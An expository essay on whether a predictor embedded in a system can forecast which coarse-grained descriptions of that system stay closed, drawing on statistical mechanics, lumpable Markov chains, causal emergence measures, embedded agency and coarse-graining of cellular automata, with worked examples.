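# Can a system predict which coarse-grainings of itself will hold? Limits of self-prediction for embedded models

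## The question and the concepts it needs

A coarse-graining is a description of a system that keeps a few large-scale variables and ignores the rest. A firm uses coarse-grainings of itself when it plans its next year on the assumption that it is cautious with debt or that its departments follow the budget. People do the same when they count on their own patience, and a program that schedules its own jobs may use the assumption that its queue is short at night. Some coarse-grainings keep working for years and others stop. The question is whether a predictor that is part of the system can tell which ones will still hold next year.

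An old claim about perfect prediction lies behind this question. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the situation of every body at one instant, and can analyse all this information. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would know the future as fully as the past. Laplace did not place this intelligence within the universe or limit how long it could take. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* starts instead with observers who are part of what they observe and cannot examine it from outside.

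### Microstates, coarse-grainings and macrostates

One example is a system of three bits, A, B and P. At each tick of a clock, A and B swap values, and P copies the value A had before the swap. P is a predictor that consists only of its answer. P = 1 means "A will be 1 at the next tick", and P = 0 means "A will be 0".

A microstate is a complete description of the system at one moment. Here it is a three-bit string, such as 010 for A = 0, B = 1, P = 0, so there are eight microstates. A coarse-graining groups the microstates into cells and keeps only which cell the system is in. Mathematically, this grouping is a partition, meaning that every microstate belongs to exactly one cell. Each cell is a macrostate. The table shows two coarse-grainings of the three bits over one tick. One keeps only the value of A, and the other keeps only whether A and B are equal.

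| Microstate now (A, B, P) | Microstate at the next tick | Value of A | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0, then 0 | equal, then equal |
| 001 | 000 | 0, then 0 | equal, then equal |
| 010 | 100 | 0, then 1 | different, then different |
| 011 | 100 | 0, then 1 | different, then different |
| 100 | 011 | 1, then 0 | different, then different |
| 101 | 011 | 1, then 0 | different, then different |
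| 110 | 111 | 1, then 1 | equal, then equal |
| 111 | 111 | 1, then 1 | equal, then equal |

The vocabulary comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains the large-scale behaviour of matter in terms of its particles. Describing the microstate of a gas with n molecules takes 6n numbers, three for the position and three for the momentum of each molecule. Describing its macrostate takes only a few, such as volume and temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), each microstate has exactly one macrostate, but many microstates can share one. For example, swapping two molecules changes the microstate but not the macrostate.

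Physicists also use "coarse-graining" more narrowly, to mean laying a grid over the possible positions and momenta of a single particle. Even in this case the choice of grid is a problem, because Ludwig Boltzmann's way of defining the equilibrium of a gas works only if the grid runs parallel to the position and momentum axes. Several people have tried to justify the grid, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of their justifications is fully satisfactory.

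### Forecasts of a value and forecasts of validity

Suppose someone asks a firm's finance director whether the departments will follow the budget next year. She could take the coarse-graining (within budget or over it) as given and predict which of the two macrostates the firm will be in next December, which is a forecast of a value. Or she could predict whether "within budget" and "over budget" will remain informative, which is a forecast of validity. They remain informative if the firm's standing in one quarter is enough to predict its standing in the next, or at least the odds, without knowing who runs purchasing or which contracts are about to lapse. A coarse-graining with this property is called closed, meaning that its present macrostate determines the next macrostate, or its probability, without the discarded detail.

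The three bits show why an answer to one question does not settle the other. A and B swap values at every tick, so A's next value is always the same as its previous one. P holds that previous value, so after the first tick it forecasts A correctly every time. Yet the coarse-graining that keeps only A is not closed, because A's next value depends on the discarded bit B. When A is 0, its next value is 0 if the microstate is 000 and 1 if it is 010. A system can therefore forecast a variable perfectly even when that variable gives a bad description.

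If we now keep only whether A and B are equal, the coarse-graining is closed, because swapping two bits doesn't change whether they are equal. We can tell from the rule alone that this coarse-graining is closed, but not whether A and B will be equal at the next tick.

The two forecasts also require different evidence. A value forecast concerns only the history the system will actually follow, while a validity forecast concerns every microstate in a cell, including those the system is not in, because validity depends on whether the discarded detail could have made a difference. Laplace's intelligence could forecast every value by following a single history, but to judge a coarse-graining it would have to run the laws forward from many microstates and compare the results.

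Forecasting validity makes sense even when the rule never changes, because a system can move into or out of a region where a description holds. For example, a coarse-graining that keeps A and P and discards B is not closed at the start, since B could be anything. After one tick, B and P are both copies of the old A, so P has the same value as the discarded B, and from then on A and P together determine their own next values. Similarly, a budget can become a good guide to a firm's conduct, or cease to be one, without any change in the laws of nature.

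A description can be closed and still not be useful. As Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?*, an observer can always be right by lumping all microstates into a single cell and predicting that the system will stay there. At the other extreme, a partition with one microstate per cell is also closed, at least under a deterministic rule like this one, but it leaves out no detail. The useful partitions lie between these extremes, and there are many candidates, since even eight microstates allow 4,140 partitions. In practice, as Shalizi and Moore describe it, observers start with the variables they can measure and care about, find that the current values predict the future values badly, and add variables until the predictions are good. Adding P to A was a small example of this process.

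A forum post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, illustrates the same distinction with a street map of New York. One can use the map to find the distance from Times Square to the Met. A separate question, about the map itself, is which questions it can answer reliably, given that it leaves out potholes and water mains. Reading distances off the map more carefully will not answer that. The term "self-prediction" does not always cover both kinds of question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a framework for agents that learn among other agents, uses the term for an agent's forecasts of its own actions, which are forecasts of values.

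### What changes when the predictor is inside

An embedded predictor is a physical part of the system it forecasts, as P is one of the three bits. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels in response, and he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the things around her.

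Alexei's counterpart in theory is AIXI, an idealised learning agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and that fits its observations so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of its length, so simpler environments count for more, and AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so AIXI is more powerful than any of the environments it considers, and it stands outside all of them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove the common complaint that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent. They work mainly with a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

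For forecasting, the plainest difference is size. A complete model of the system would have to include a complete model of the predictor, which alone would be as big as the predictor. P has one bit and specifying a microstate takes three, so P can report only which of two cells the system is in, which means it has to use a coarse-graining. Forecasts of validity can require even more bits. Singling out one of the 4,140 partitions takes 13 bits, more than the whole system contains.

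*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* notes, however, that a system with enough symmetry may have a perfect compressed description. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent smaller than the world might even know the true physics and initial conditions, but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

An agent too small to store even one exact hypothesis about the world cannot have the truth among the hypotheses it weighs. Demski and Garrabrant describe which of the usual learning guarantees survive in that case. A Bayesian predictor reweights its hypotheses by how well they predicted the evidence. If it initially gives hypothesis h the weight π(h), and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, its total score will fall short of h's by at most log(1/π(h)), however long the run, even if every hypothesis is false. But it may estimate hidden variables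 badly and get the causal structure wrong. The surviving guarantee therefore covers forecasts of values, but not whether the predictor has identified the right variables, which is closer to validity.

An embedded predictor also has to compute while the system runs, whereas Laplace's intelligence can take any amount of time. P needs one tick to copy A. A predictor that needed two ticks would produce the same answer only after A had already taken the predicted value. The predictor's computation is also part of the system's evolution, since every change in P is a change in the microstate.

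A forecast can also affect the thing it predicts. Under the rule above, neither A nor B depends on P, so P's answers don't affect them. If the rule were changed so that A took its next value from P, every answer would come true because P gave it. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives a messier, everyday example in which a traffic map recommends a quiet road, many drivers follow the recommendation, and the road fills up. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a construction crew that looks at a map of an unfinished road and then deliberately builds the road so that the map is wrong. Diagonal arguments in logic follow the same pattern.

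People disagree about whether to include such cases from the start. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* proposes first working out how a map can be reliable when it does not describe itself, in the expectation that the right treatment of self-describing maps will follow. A commenter replied that self-reference may change the kind of thing a belief has to be. On this view, a probability that expresses ignorance might differ fundamentally from one that a predictor must adopt because the outcome depends on its own belief. The three-bit example partly supports the post. Closure is a property of the rule for all three bits, so an outside observer can check it in the same way whichever bit is the predictor, but the commenter's worry applies once the predictor has to do the checking.

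### The halting problem and undecidability

Some limits on prediction do not depend on the predictor being part of the system it predicts. Stating them requires an exact definition of what a computer can do, and the standard one uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state comes next, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Such a machine can carry out any computer algorithm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, Alan Turing introduced these machines to prove that no general method can decide every statement of first-order logic, the basic formal language of mathematics.

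The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm does this correctly in every case. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program still running after a billion steps may stop at the next step or never.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that Turing's 1936 paper does not contain this result, although textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run forever and asked which of them would keep producing digits without end. Stephen Kleene gave the halting result in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still find it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he proved that whether a program will ever print a given symbol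 is undecidable, and that problem translates easily into the halting problem.

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. A single question can't be undecidable in this sense, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if we don't know which. Both kinds of forecast can form classes of yes-or-no questions. One class contains the question "Will this system ever enter that macrostate?" for each system and macrostate, and the other contains "Is this coarse-graining of this system closed?" for each system and coarse-graining. Whether either class is undecidable depends on which systems it includes.

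It is decidable for systems like the three bits. A deterministic system of n bits has 2ⁿ microstates, so it must begin to repeat itself within 2ⁿ ticks, and an outsider with enough time can work through every case, as in the table above. Svozil therefore states the result for physical systems on the assumption of unbounded memory and time. He also distinguishes determinism from predictability. Each step of a system may follow from the last by a computable rule, even though no general method can determine what the system will do over an unlimited run. A computer outside such a system faces the same limit as one inside it. Alexei could escape this limit only if, like AIXI, he could not be run on any computer.

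## Tests of whether a coarse-graining holds

### The exact test

To test whether a coarse-graining of a deterministic system is closed, start from any microstate and compare two routes. On one route the system runs for a tick and an observer then notes which cell it is in. On the other route the observer notes the cell first and applies a rule that refers only to cells. The coarse-graining is closed if a single rule for cells makes both routes end in the same cell, whichever microstate they start from. In symbols, let T move a microstate x forward by one tick and let g assign a microstate to its cell. There must then be a rule S for cells such that

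g(T(x)) = S(g(x)) for every x.

Evolving and then grouping must give the same result as grouping and then evolving, which means the two operations must commute. In the three-bit system, the grouping by whether A and B are equal passes this test, with the rule "stay in the same cell". The grouping by the value of A fails because the microstates 000 and 010 share a cell now but are in different cells one tick later, and one such pair rules out every possible S.

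When a system involves chance, the test compares probabilities. The usual model is a Markov chain, which moves among states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* gives the matching condition, lumpability, which requires any two microstates in the same cell to have the same total probability of moving into each cell. The grouped process is then also a Markov chain, and its transition probabilities don't depend on where the system started.

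Suppose a firm's spending each quarter is in one of three states: A (within budget), B (slightly over) or C (far over). The letters now stand for states, not bits. The firm moves between them with these probabilities:

| This quarter | Next quarter A | Next quarter B | Next quarter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The finance director's categories, "within budget" and "over budget", merge B and C. Both return to A with probability 0.2 and stay over budget with probability 0.8, so the merger is exact. B and C have different chances of leading to B or to C, but that difference doesn't affect the probability of moving between the director's categories.

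Forecasting that these categories will hold next year means forecasting that B and C will still have equal chances of returning to A. The chance itself may change. If it rose to 0.4 for both, the director would need new odds but could keep her categories. If it fell to 0.1 for C alone, she would have to know how far over budget the firm was. More generally, *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), a preprint on dynamics at several scales, allows exact closure at each moment under a macro rule that changes over time.

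*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) works through a physical case, the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each tick, one of n molecules, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the first chamber holds z molecules, its count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on z, so the count is an exactly closed description. With 40 molecules, it replaces about a trillion microstates with 41 macrostates.

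Most groupings of most chains fail the test, and Rosas and colleagues call lumpability the exception. Where it holds, it can greatly reduce the computation a simulation needs. They cite a model of refugee movements in which, under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is closed. The computation needed to simulate those numbers depends mainly on how many locations there are, and hardly at all on how many people.

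### Approximate closure

Merging A and B instead gives the categories "far over budget" and "everything else". A leads to C with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.3. The merger fails because these probabilities differ by 0.05, so no single probability of moving from "everything else" to "far over budget" is right for both A and B.

The miss is small enough that the description may still be good. In the long run this firm spends 4 quarters in 14 in A, 5 in B and 5 in C, so its average chance of moving to C from the merged cell is about 0.278. A forecaster who always used that number would be wrong by less than 0.03, whether the firm was in A or B. The difference between starting in A and starting in B also fades. The chances of being in C differ by 0.025 after two quarters and by about 0.01 after three. In other systems, such as chaotic ones, the discarded detail can matter more at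 each step.

Another way to measure the miss uses information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Write H(Y | X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The cost of discarding the detail is then

H(next macrostate | present macrostate) − H(next macrostate | present microstate).

This chain can get from any state to any other and has no fixed cycle, so the loss is zero exactly when the grouping is lumpable. Merging A and B loses about 0.0014 bits a quarter, which would take a very long record to detect.

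A coarse-graining is approximately closed if its miss stays below some tolerance, but the size of the miss depends on how it is measured. The figure of 0.05 compares the two microstates directly, regardless of how often the firm visits them, while the figure of 0.0014 bits weights them by how often they occur. If the firm hardly ever entered B, the second figure would be even smaller and the first would not change. A forecast that a description will "nearly" hold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the tolerance and how far ahead the description has to work.

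Approximate closure can also be treated as a search for the smaller Markov chain most similar to the grouped original, as in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022). This chain is simpler to compute with than the grouped original, which need not be a Markov chain. Because measurements are noisy in practice, people need algorithms that look for nearly lumpable groupings, and Rosas and colleagues list several.

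A coarse-graining can fail even when a coarser one holds. Merging A and B is inexact, but merging all three states, A, B and C, gives a single cell, which is trivially closed. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* includes the general version of this, and adds that once exact closure fails, coarsening in small steps is not guaranteed to give either smaller or larger errors than coarsening all at once.

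### Informational, causal and computational closure

In the tests above, a description can use only the present macrostate. Rosas and colleagues allow it to use the whole history of macrostates and define three kinds of closure on that basis.

Their definitions build on the ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its full history does. It consists of groups of histories and the probabilities of moving between those groups. Two histories belong to the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. A coarse-graining has its own ε-machine, which groups histories of macrostates. It also has a υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which groups histories of microstates that give the same probabilities for future macrostates.

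A coarse-graining is informationally closed if knowing the history of microstates doesn't help predict future macrostates once the history of macrostates is known. It is causally closed if its ε-machine and υ-machine coincide. The macrostates then reflect every distinction among microstates that affects future macrostates. It is computationally closed if its ε-machine can be obtained by grouping the states of the ε-machine for the microstates, so that a model of the coarse level is a simplified model of the fine one.

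Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure and causal closure are equivalent, although informational closure looks weaker because it compares amounts of information rather than the structure of two models. They also prove that both imply computational closure if the coarse-graining depends only on the present microstate.

Computational closure does not imply informational or causal closure. One of their counterexamples, a chain with four states, amounts to a device with a display and a hidden slot, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every tick, the device moves the digit in the slot to the display and tosses a fair coin to refill the slot. The coarse-graining keeps only the display. The display's history is a sequence of fair coin tosses, so its ε-machine has a single state, and a single state is a simplification of any model. The coarse-graining is therefore computationally closed. But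 anyone who can see the slot knows the next digit for certain, so the coarse-graining is neither informationally nor causally closed, and discarding the slot loses one bit of predictive information per tick.

Someone who could see only the display could not discover this, because its record looks exactly like that of a fair coin, however long it grows. A predictor that judges a coarse-graining only by its own coarse records can therefore mistake missing information for chance. The result also depends on how the device starts. If someone sets the slot to 1, the next digit must be 1, so the display no longer behaves like a fair coin from the first tick. Rosas and colleagues regard informational closure as the more robust property because it depends mostly on the transition probabilities and not on how often the system occupies each state.

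Some coarse-grainings that fail the exact test hold if the description can use its history. In the three-bit system, the coarse-graining that keeps only the value of A fails the exact test, but two successive values of A determine all later ones because A and B keep swapping, so it is informationally closed. Rosas and colleagues give a similar case, a ring of four states visited in order and grouped in pairs. Such a description holds only if its user can store the previous value, and P provided that storage when it joined A.

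Closure in the observed record may also fail when someone intervenes. In the three-bit system, A and P together predict their own next values only as long as P equals B. If someone flips P, the prediction of A is wrong. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* states in general terms that observational closure does not guarantee closure under intervention. Rosas and colleagues likewise limit the causal reading of their result to systems whose microstates are fully observed. Otherwise, they say, causal closure is only a best guess from the available data. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) treats informational closure and commutation as separate conditions and finds that they differ somewhat when chance is involved.

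A system usually has more than one closed coarse-graining. The set of all partitions, ordered from fine to coarse, is a lattice, and according to Rosas and colleagues, the causally closed ones form a smaller lattice within it. In the budget example, the full lattice has five partitions, three of which are closed: the microstates themselves, the division into A and "over budget", and the single cell. A larger example is a random walker on a network of tightly knit communities. The community the walker is in can be closed, and so can a coarser description, the size of that community.

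Two different coarse-grainings can have the same ε-machine. For example, if a system contains two identical copies of a process, each copy is a closed description, but both carry out the same computation. Rosas and colleagues therefore propose a third lattice, whose members are the distinct ε-machines, to map which computations take place at which level.

### Effective information and causal emergence

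The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, introduced a different kind of test in 2013. It measures how strongly the states at a given level determine what comes next, and compares the levels by this strength. The measure is called effective information, and it comes from an imagined experiment. An experimenter puts the system into each of its n states equally often, records the next state each time, and calculates how much information the imposed state (the cause, C) gives about the next one (the effect, E). As Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, writes it,

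effective information = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n,

where

determinism = 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n, and degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n.

Effective information is H(E) − H(E | C), where H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect before the cause is known and H(E | C) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. It increases with determinism, which is high when each state has few possible successors, and decreases with degeneracy, which is high when many states lead to the same successor.

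Under the 2013 theory, a system shows causal emergence if some coarse-graining of it has more effective information than its microstates. One of Hoel's examples has eight states, four of which lead to one another at random. Determinism minus degeneracy is two-thirds for the microstates, so their effective information is 2 bits of a possible 3. Merging the four random states removes the noise and leaves five states, each of which always leads to a different state. This raises the effective information to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

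The 2025 revision drops the factor log₂ n and compares levels on determinism minus degeneracy alone. Hoel argues that effective information underestimates causal emergence, and that the factor is unnecessary once the analysis covers many levels. In a chain of eight states that forms two separate blocks of four, with random movement inside each block, it is natural to describe the system by which block it is in. Yet effective information is 1 bit for both the eight microstates and the two blocks, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory. The revised measure rises from one-third for the microstates to 1 for the blocks. The revision also adds up the gains along a path of successive mergers, whereas the 2013 theory looked for a single best level.

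The two versions also give different results for the budget example. The table gives the largest miss and both measures for each grouping. For the inexact merger, the calculation assumes that A and B are equally likely within their cell.

| Grouping | Largest miss | Effective information (bits) | Determinism minus degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
| B and C merged | 0 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
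| A and B merged | 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| All in one cell | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Under the 2013 theory the finance director's categories are worse than the microstates, and under the revision they are better.

*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the revised measure from a single path to the whole lattice of partitions. In one six-state system, the microstates score 0.63. A grouping that pairs the states well scores 0.84, while a poor grouping with the same number of cells scores 0.13. The number of cells alone is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a description. These calculations assume that the analyst knows every transition probability exactly, but a predictor inside the system would first have to learn them.

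Critics object that effective information depends on a distribution the experimenter imposes. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) explains that a macro-level experiment must give every macrostate equal weight and then maximize uncertainty about the microstate within each cell. In the budget example, the experimenter would put the firm in A one time in three when intervening on microstates, and one time in two when intervening on the director's categories. Without intervention, the firm is in A two times in seven. Some of the difference in effective information between levels may therefore come from the experiment rather than the firm.

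Hoel lists Scott Aaronson, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee among those who criticised the uniform distribution. In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Eberhardt and Lee also argue that the macro-level interventions are ambiguous. For example, if A and B are merged, the firm can be put into the merged cell by putting it in either A or B, and the chance of moving to C is 0.25 in one case and 0.3 in the other. The calculation gives the average, 0.275, which is not the correct probability for either state.

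*A Law of Emergence* (2025) defends the uniform distribution. Because a badly chosen probe may reveal more about itself than about the system, the paper recommends maximum uncertainty, which adds the fewest arbitrary assumptions. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel compared choosing a level to choosing a code for a noisy channel. On this view, a system has a fixed causal capacity, and for some systems only a macro-level model uses all of it. In 2025 he added that equal weights should apply separately at each level. Otherwise, a study of how a light switch controls a bulb would have to weight the switch's settings by the number of atoms involved.

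He also replies that the revised theory doesn't need the uniform distribution, because gains can appear even with the distribution the system itself produces. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) supports this for many measures. The one exception it found was effective information itself under the observed distribution. Effective information shows no gain there because it becomes the ordinary information that the present state carries about the next, which discarding detail can never increase.

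The budget example supports the reply only in part. With observed frequencies, merging B and C still raises determinism minus degeneracy from 0.055 to 0.062, but it lowers the information about the next state from 0.088 bits to 0.062. The score rises only because the revision divides this information by log₂ n, where n is the number of states, and log₂ n is smaller for two states than for three. The reply removes the dependence on a uniform distribution, but in this example the result then depends on the choice to divide by log₂ n.

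Exact closure avoids the dispute because it depends only on the system's rule and the partition. Hoel objects that closure alone identifies valid compressions but does not show what a macro level contributes causally. That matters for a theory of causation, but someone who wants to know whether a description will keep working mostly needs a valid compression. Hoel also requires valid compressions. He starts the chain from every state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards any coarse-graining whose probabilities deviate at all from the true ones.

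### Trivial coarse-grainings

A description can pass the tests of closure even if it gives no information about the system's state. For example, a coarse-graining that puts every microstate in a single cell passes the exact test, lumpability and all three of Rosas and colleagues' tests, because the next cell is always known.

A variable can also change constantly and still be trivial. If one part of a system is pure noise, such as an independent coin toss at every time step, it is informationally and causally closed. Its microstates add nothing to the forecast because no information can improve it. Rosas and colleagues handle this case with ε-machines. The noise and the single cell both have a one-state ε-machine, so they count as the same trivial computation. Some, but not all, conserved quantities in cellular automata are trivial in this sense.

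Effective information is zero for both the single cell and the noise, so it can be used to exclude them. But it isn't a test of closure, because it is positive for the inexact merger of A and B. A meaningful coarse-graining must therefore be at least approximately closed and also retain some information.

The information a coarse-graining retains can be measured by how much the present macrostate gives about the next, or by how well the macrostate identifies the microstate. By the first measure, using observed frequencies, the budget microstates carry 0.088 bits, the director's categories 0.062 and the single cell none. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later versions of Hoel's theory add a condition of the second kind, requiring macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy as well as have the highest effective information. The two measures can disagree,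 since a coin-toss variable gives one bit about the present microstate and none about the future. How much information is enough, and about what, depends partly on what the predictor needs the description for.

The two conditions can also fail separately over time. Suppose that next year the firm has a 0.5 chance of being within budget each quarter, whatever its state in the quarter before. The director's categories would still be exactly closed, and anyone who had forecast this would be correct. But knowing that the firm was over budget one quarter would no longer help her predict whether it would be within budget the next.

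## Searching for valid coarse-grainings in cellular automata

The tests above apply to a coarse-graining that has already been chosen. To predict which coarse-grainings will hold, a predictor must first find candidates to test. Cellular automata are useful for studying this search because their rules are short and exact, yet some produce very complicated behavior.

### Elementary rules and computational irreducibility

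A cellular automaton is a grid of sites, each holding one of a few symbols. Most authors call the sites cells, but "site" avoids confusion with the cells of a partition. At each time step, the same rule updates every site at once, using only the current symbols in that site's neighbourhood. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced these systems in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate self-reproduction.

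Stephen Wolfram studied the simplest family, the elementary automata. Their sites form a line and hold 0 or 1, and each site's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight results as a binary number. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes elementary automata as minimal models for studying how local rules produce global behaviour.

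| Neighbourhood now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state, class 2 automata produce periodic or nested patterns, and class 3 automata look random. In class 4, small structures move across a regular background and interact. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement, and there is no agreed procedure for assigning a rule to a class.

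Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find their state after a million ticks with much less work than running them for a million ticks. This definition is loose because it isn't always clear how to compare the work done by different computers. The limits on predicting rule 110 are more firmly established, because it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting line, which makes some questions about its long-run behaviour undecidable.

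### Israeli and Goldenfeld's procedure

Irreducibility limits forecasts of the full microstate, which physicists rarely need. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld therefore asked whether an irreducible automaton could have a coarse-graining that is easy to predict. They presented their method in a 2004 letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and extended it in a 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

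The method first cuts the line into blocks of N sites and treats each block's contents as a single symbol. A block of three sites, for example, has eight possible symbols, from 000 to 111.

The next step is to compute the rule F the blocks follow. For every possible row of three neighbouring blocks, one runs the automaton for N ticks and records what the middle block then contains. Influence travels at most one site per tick, so after N ticks the middle block can depend only on itself and the blocks beside it. No information has been lost yet, because F is the original rule in larger units.

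The loss comes with the choice of a projection P, which maps the block symbols onto a smaller set. The last step checks that the projected rule is single-valued. Whenever two rows of three blocks look the same after projection, their results must also look the same after projection:

P(F(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = P(F(y₁, y₂, y₃)) whenever P(xᵢ) = P(yᵢ) for i = 1, 2, 3.

If this condition holds, one can derive a rule for the projected symbols, and the coarse line is itself a cellular automaton. This is the exact test of closure, applied over N ticks instead of one. If even one pair of rows violates the condition, the projection fails and one must try another projection or block size.

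Rule 146, a class 3 rule whose output looks random, has a valid coarse-graining with blocks of three sites. The projection maps 111 to 1 and the other seven blocks to 0. To find the coarse rule, we need to know when the middle block will be 111 after three ticks.

Under rule 146 a site becomes 1 only if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001. This means that three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row at the previous tick. If the first of the three sites had the neighbourhood 100, the second would need 001, and the third's neighbourhood would then start with 01, which always gives 0. If the first had 001, the second's neighbourhood would start with 01 and also give 0. So the first must have had 111, which forces the other two to have had 111 as well. By the same argument, five 1s in a row come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

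So the middle block becomes 111 in exactly one of the 512 cases, when all nine sites are 1. In projected symbols, a coarse site becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This is rule 128, which belongs to class 1.

The coarse rule lets us predict how solid stretches of 1s shrink without simulating the random-looking activity around them. A stretch of 100 full blocks loses one block at each end every three ticks and is gone after 150 ticks. But the projection discards everything about the surrounding activity. Replacing one non-111 block with a different non-111 block can alter a growing area of the fine pattern without changing the coarse pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the discarded detail relevant in such cases because the later fine pattern depends on it.

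The procedure can also discard irrelevant detail, whose effects die out. For rule 146 with blocks of six sites, two pairs of the 64 symbols soon lead to the same result, so 62 symbols are enough. The coarse-grained automaton loses almost no information, but it is no easier to predict than rule 146.

The reduction to rule 128 has its own weakness. It stays closed forever, but from a random start almost no blocks are 111 after a few ticks, so it has almost nothing left to describe. If each site starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, the chance that a given block is 111 falls from 1/8 initially to 1/512 after three ticks and 1/32,768 after six.

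### Which rules have coarse-grainings

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 rules they failed to coarse-grain were 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the variants obtained by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. Rule 154 belongs to class 2, and rules 30, 45 and 106 belong to class 3. The apparent complexity of a rule never increased under coarse-graining.

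Some of the successful coarse-grainings are useful descriptions. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a 1 is a car that moves right if the next site is empty. With blocks of two sites, the number of cars in each block follows a closed rule, meaning that the current counts are enough to determine later ones. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

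Other valid coarse-grainings predict almost nothing. For example, rule 110 can be coarse-grained to rule 0, under which every site becomes 0 after one tick. The coarse-graining divides the line into blocks of five sites and maps 01010 to 1 and every other block to 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, which can appear only in the starting line. Every block therefore maps to 0 from the first coarse step onwards, and the coarse description predicts only that 01010 will be absent.

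Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that this case is trivial, since it is not very surprising that some patterns can appear only at the start. They looked for a better example in a 14-symbol automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to emulate all others. Its design leaves some rule-table entries open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld set these entries to keep a site's present symbol, they found several coarse-grainings under which every coarse site keeps its value forever. One uses two-site blocks and four coarse symbols. It tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the original and leaves out the more complicated activity.

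In this example, no algorithm can answer every question about what the automaton will eventually do, but one finite check shows that the coarse-graining is valid from every starting line of cells and at every later time. This result depends on how the open entries were filled.

The 2004 paper constructs another case, in which each site holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Keeping only the digits gives a predictable description of an irreducible system. But the letters never influence the digits, so this amounts to ignoring a second system on the same line.

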